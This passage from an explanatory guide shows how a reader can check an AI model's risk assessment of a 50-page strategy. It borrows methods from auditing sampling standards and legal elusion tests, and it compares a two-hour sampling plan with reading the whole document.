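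In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model's answer was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A physician already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read the source more generously. Either way, physicians who knew the right answer often gave it up after reading a source that seemed to contradict it.

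*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments in which participants judged claims about data. The citations being tested opened a small window showing the analysis behind each claim. Participants tended to find correct claims more accurate with these citations than without any explanation, and they found wrong claims less accurate. The researchers suspect that the window helped because its contents were easier to understand than program code.

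A citation may therefore help when the evidence is easy to inspect and mislead when the reader needs judgement to interpret it. "The grant is €40 million (p. 31)" is easy to check against the page. "The plan depends on the grant" takes more judgement, because a page that discusses the grant at length can seem to support the claim without showing any dependence. For decisive claims, the reader should write down the words on the page that establish the claim, as in the hand check described earlier. If the reader can't find any, the page probably seemed to support the claim only because it covers the same topic.

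### What auditors do

Auditors have long had to draw conclusions from accounts too large to read in full. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, separates the two aims of this section. Auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount. These items don't count as part of the sample. Auditors can divide the rest into groups of similar items, for instance by value, and sample from each group.

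The standard also specifies how to combine the results. If an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements totaling $3,000, the projected overstatement is $60,000, because the sample is a twentieth of the total. The auditor adds this to any errors found among the individually examined items. The calculation with the 12 decisive and ten random pairs followed the same rule.

In monetary-unit sampling, auditors go further and give every euro the same chance of selection, so a €160 million invoice is four times as likely to be in the sample as a €40 million one. If this method were applied to the assessment, the price of the trams would be four times as likely to be checked as the grant.

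But many claims, such as "The authority will withdraw 12 bus routes in 2028", have no monetary amount, even though they may matter a great deal to the board. A reader could instead make pairs behind a "high" rating three times as likely to be selected as the others, then correct for those weights when estimating the error rate. However, weights based on the model's own ratings would make the pairs behind a grave risk less likely to be checked if the model had wrongly rated it low, so people who know the authority should set the weights.

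Accounting errors can also be added up, and an overstatement can offset an understatement, but there is no meaningful way to add a wrong delivery date to an invented refusal by the ministry. Auditors also have other evidence, such as the company's controls over how it records transactions, while a reader of an assessment usually knows little about how the model produced it.

Under the standard, an auditor who can't examine a sampled item, for example because documents are missing, considers whether treating it as wrong would change the conclusion. A reader who can't decipher a scanned page can do the same instead of quietly replacing the pair with an easier one.

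The PCAOB also points out that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded debts might examine later payments, since a payment in February may settle a bill that the company should have recorded in December. Similarly, a reviewer looking for risks missing from a risk assessment would examine the strategy itself.

### Testing what the search discarded

Lawyers face the problem of omissions on a much larger scale. In US civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents from its files and uses search terms or software to find them. Lawyers estimate what the search missed with an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample of the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

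A 2023 order by Favro in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* illustrates how little a low rate can prove. Favro was the special master, whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence in the patent case. Deal Genius had discarded 590,706 documents. It reviewed a sample of 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%.

That low rate, applied to the whole pile, implies about 490 missed documents, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 1,800. The company had just handed over 54. One further search term then found 28 more, all relevant. When the other side asked for another term, which matched 50 documents, Favro ordered Deal Genius to review them. He explained in his order that a low rate may not be enough when the discarded pile is huge and relevant documents are rare.

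*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through a similar case. Three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discarded pile imply between 60 and 810 in the whole pile. If the reviewers judged every sampled document correctly, the search had found between 83% and 99% of the relevant documents.

In a risk assessment, the pages that no entry cites are the closest equivalent to a discarded pile. Suppose the 60 pairs cite 28 of the invented strategy's 50 pages, and the 22 uncited pages include page 44, which contains the depot lease. Drawing ten random pages from the 22 instead of from all 50 raises the chance of including page 44 from 20% to 45%, and reading all 22 guarantees it. A colleague or a short script can list the uncited pages, so the reader doesn't need to see the model's risks first.

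Uncited pages are a good place to look for missing risks but a poor basis for estimating coverage, because the model can also miss risks on pages it cites. For example, it may have cited page 22 for the price of the trams and overlooked a penalty clause further down. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of a related problem in legal searches. Sampling only discarded documents can make a search look more complete than it was, so the article recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified, both relevant and irrelevant.

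The legal method also assumes that a reviewer can judge each document by itself, which isn't true of the page with the depot lease. A reviewer can read a whole 50-page strategy in an afternoon, which is impossible with 590,706 documents.

### A two-hour plan

The following plan applies these methods to the invented assessment. It assumes that checking a pair takes three minutes and that reading a page and noting its risks also takes three, though a page full of tables could easily take ten.

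| Step | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules | Decide which results will lead to a full review | 5 |
| 2. Read ten random pages | Note every important risk, with the assessment still closed | 30 |
| 3. Compare | Look for these risks in the assessment | 5 |
| 4. Test the page numbers | Look up two references from different chapters | 5 |
| 5. Check the decisive pairs | All 12 pairs behind the contract decision | 36 |
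| 6. Check random pairs | Ten of the other 48 | 30 |
| 7. Finish | Recheck failures and write up the results | 9 |

The page-number test comes before the other checks because it can prevent repeated false failures. If both references are off by the same number of pages, the reader corrects the remaining references by that amount before going on.

The reader should choose the decisive pairs by asking which facts would change the board's vote if they were wrong. Some of these facts may underlie a risk that the model rated low. If the decision depends on a claim of absence, such as "the strategy has no fallback if the grant fails", checking that claim will take more than three minutes.

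The reader fixes the rules first because it is tempting, after an hour's work, to explain an error away or to keep checking until the results look better. These rules would be reasonable for the invented assessment:

- **Missing risks:** If the ten pages reveal one grave risk that the assessment omits, or two other important ones, read the remaining 40 pages.
- **Decisive pairs:** If only the page number is wrong, correct it and continue. If the claim itself is wrong, check every pair in that entry and postpone the decision until someone has corrected it. Two wrong claims lead to a check of all 60 pairs.
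- **Random pairs:** If none of the ten is wrong, stop. If one is wrong, check ten more, and check all the rest if another error turns up. If two or more of the first ten are wrong, check all the rest immediately.

The rule for random pairs can be tested by calculation before anyone uses it. The table assumes that the reader recognises every error.

| Wrong pairs among the 48 | Chance that the rule leads to a full check |
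|---|---|
| 2 (4%) | 13% |
| 5 (10%) | 59% |
| 10 (21%) | 92% |

The rule reliably detects a bad list but not a mediocre one. Suppose one of the six wrong pairs is decisive and the other five are among the 48. Step 5 should find the decisive one, but the random sample leads to a full check only 59% of the time. Even after ten clean checks, we can't rule out at the 95% level that 11 of the 48 are wrong.

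Auditors would often want a larger check. For tests of whether a company follows its own controls, the PCAOB suggests that a tolerable failure rate of 5% or less may be reasonable if auditors rely heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if they have other evidence. A reader who can't accept 5 wrong pairs among the 48 should draw 20 at the start. This adds half an hour and, if 5 pairs are wrong, finds at least one of them 94% of the time.

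The write-up should give the result of each check separately: "12 decisive pairs checked, one wrong and corrected; ten of the other 48 checked at random, none wrong; ten pages read, one minor risk missing." A colleague can then see which claims someone has checked and which no one has.

### Compared with reading all 50 pages

Reading the whole strategy at three minutes a page takes 150 minutes, only 30 more than the plan's 120, but it leaves the model's references unchecked. Checking the 12 decisive pairs adds 36 minutes, for a total of 186.

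The saving of about an hour depends on the assessment passing the page test. If it fails, the reader has to read the other 40 pages, which takes another 120 minutes. Suppose ten important risks are missing, as in the invented assessment, each on a different page, and the depot lease is the only grave one. The rule for missing risks then leads to a full reading 68% of the time, so the plan takes an average of 201 minutes, longer than reading everything from the start. If only two lesser risks were missing, the chance would be 4% and the average 124 minutes. (Neither average includes further checks of references.)

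For a single 50-page strategy and an important decision, reading the whole document is therefore better unless the reader already has good reason to trust the model's coverage. A full reading also gives the reader the context to judge the ratings. The plan makes more sense when the reader has several strategies to review or the decision is minor.

The plan also saves far more time on a longer document, but it is less likely to catch missing risks. Reading a 250-page strategy takes twelve and a half hours under the same assumption, while the plan still takes two. If ten risks are missing, each on a different page, ten random pages include at least one of them only 34% of the time, compared with 92% for a 50-page strategy. The reader would have to sample roughly 50 pages to raise that to about 90%, which takes as long as reading the entire shorter strategy.
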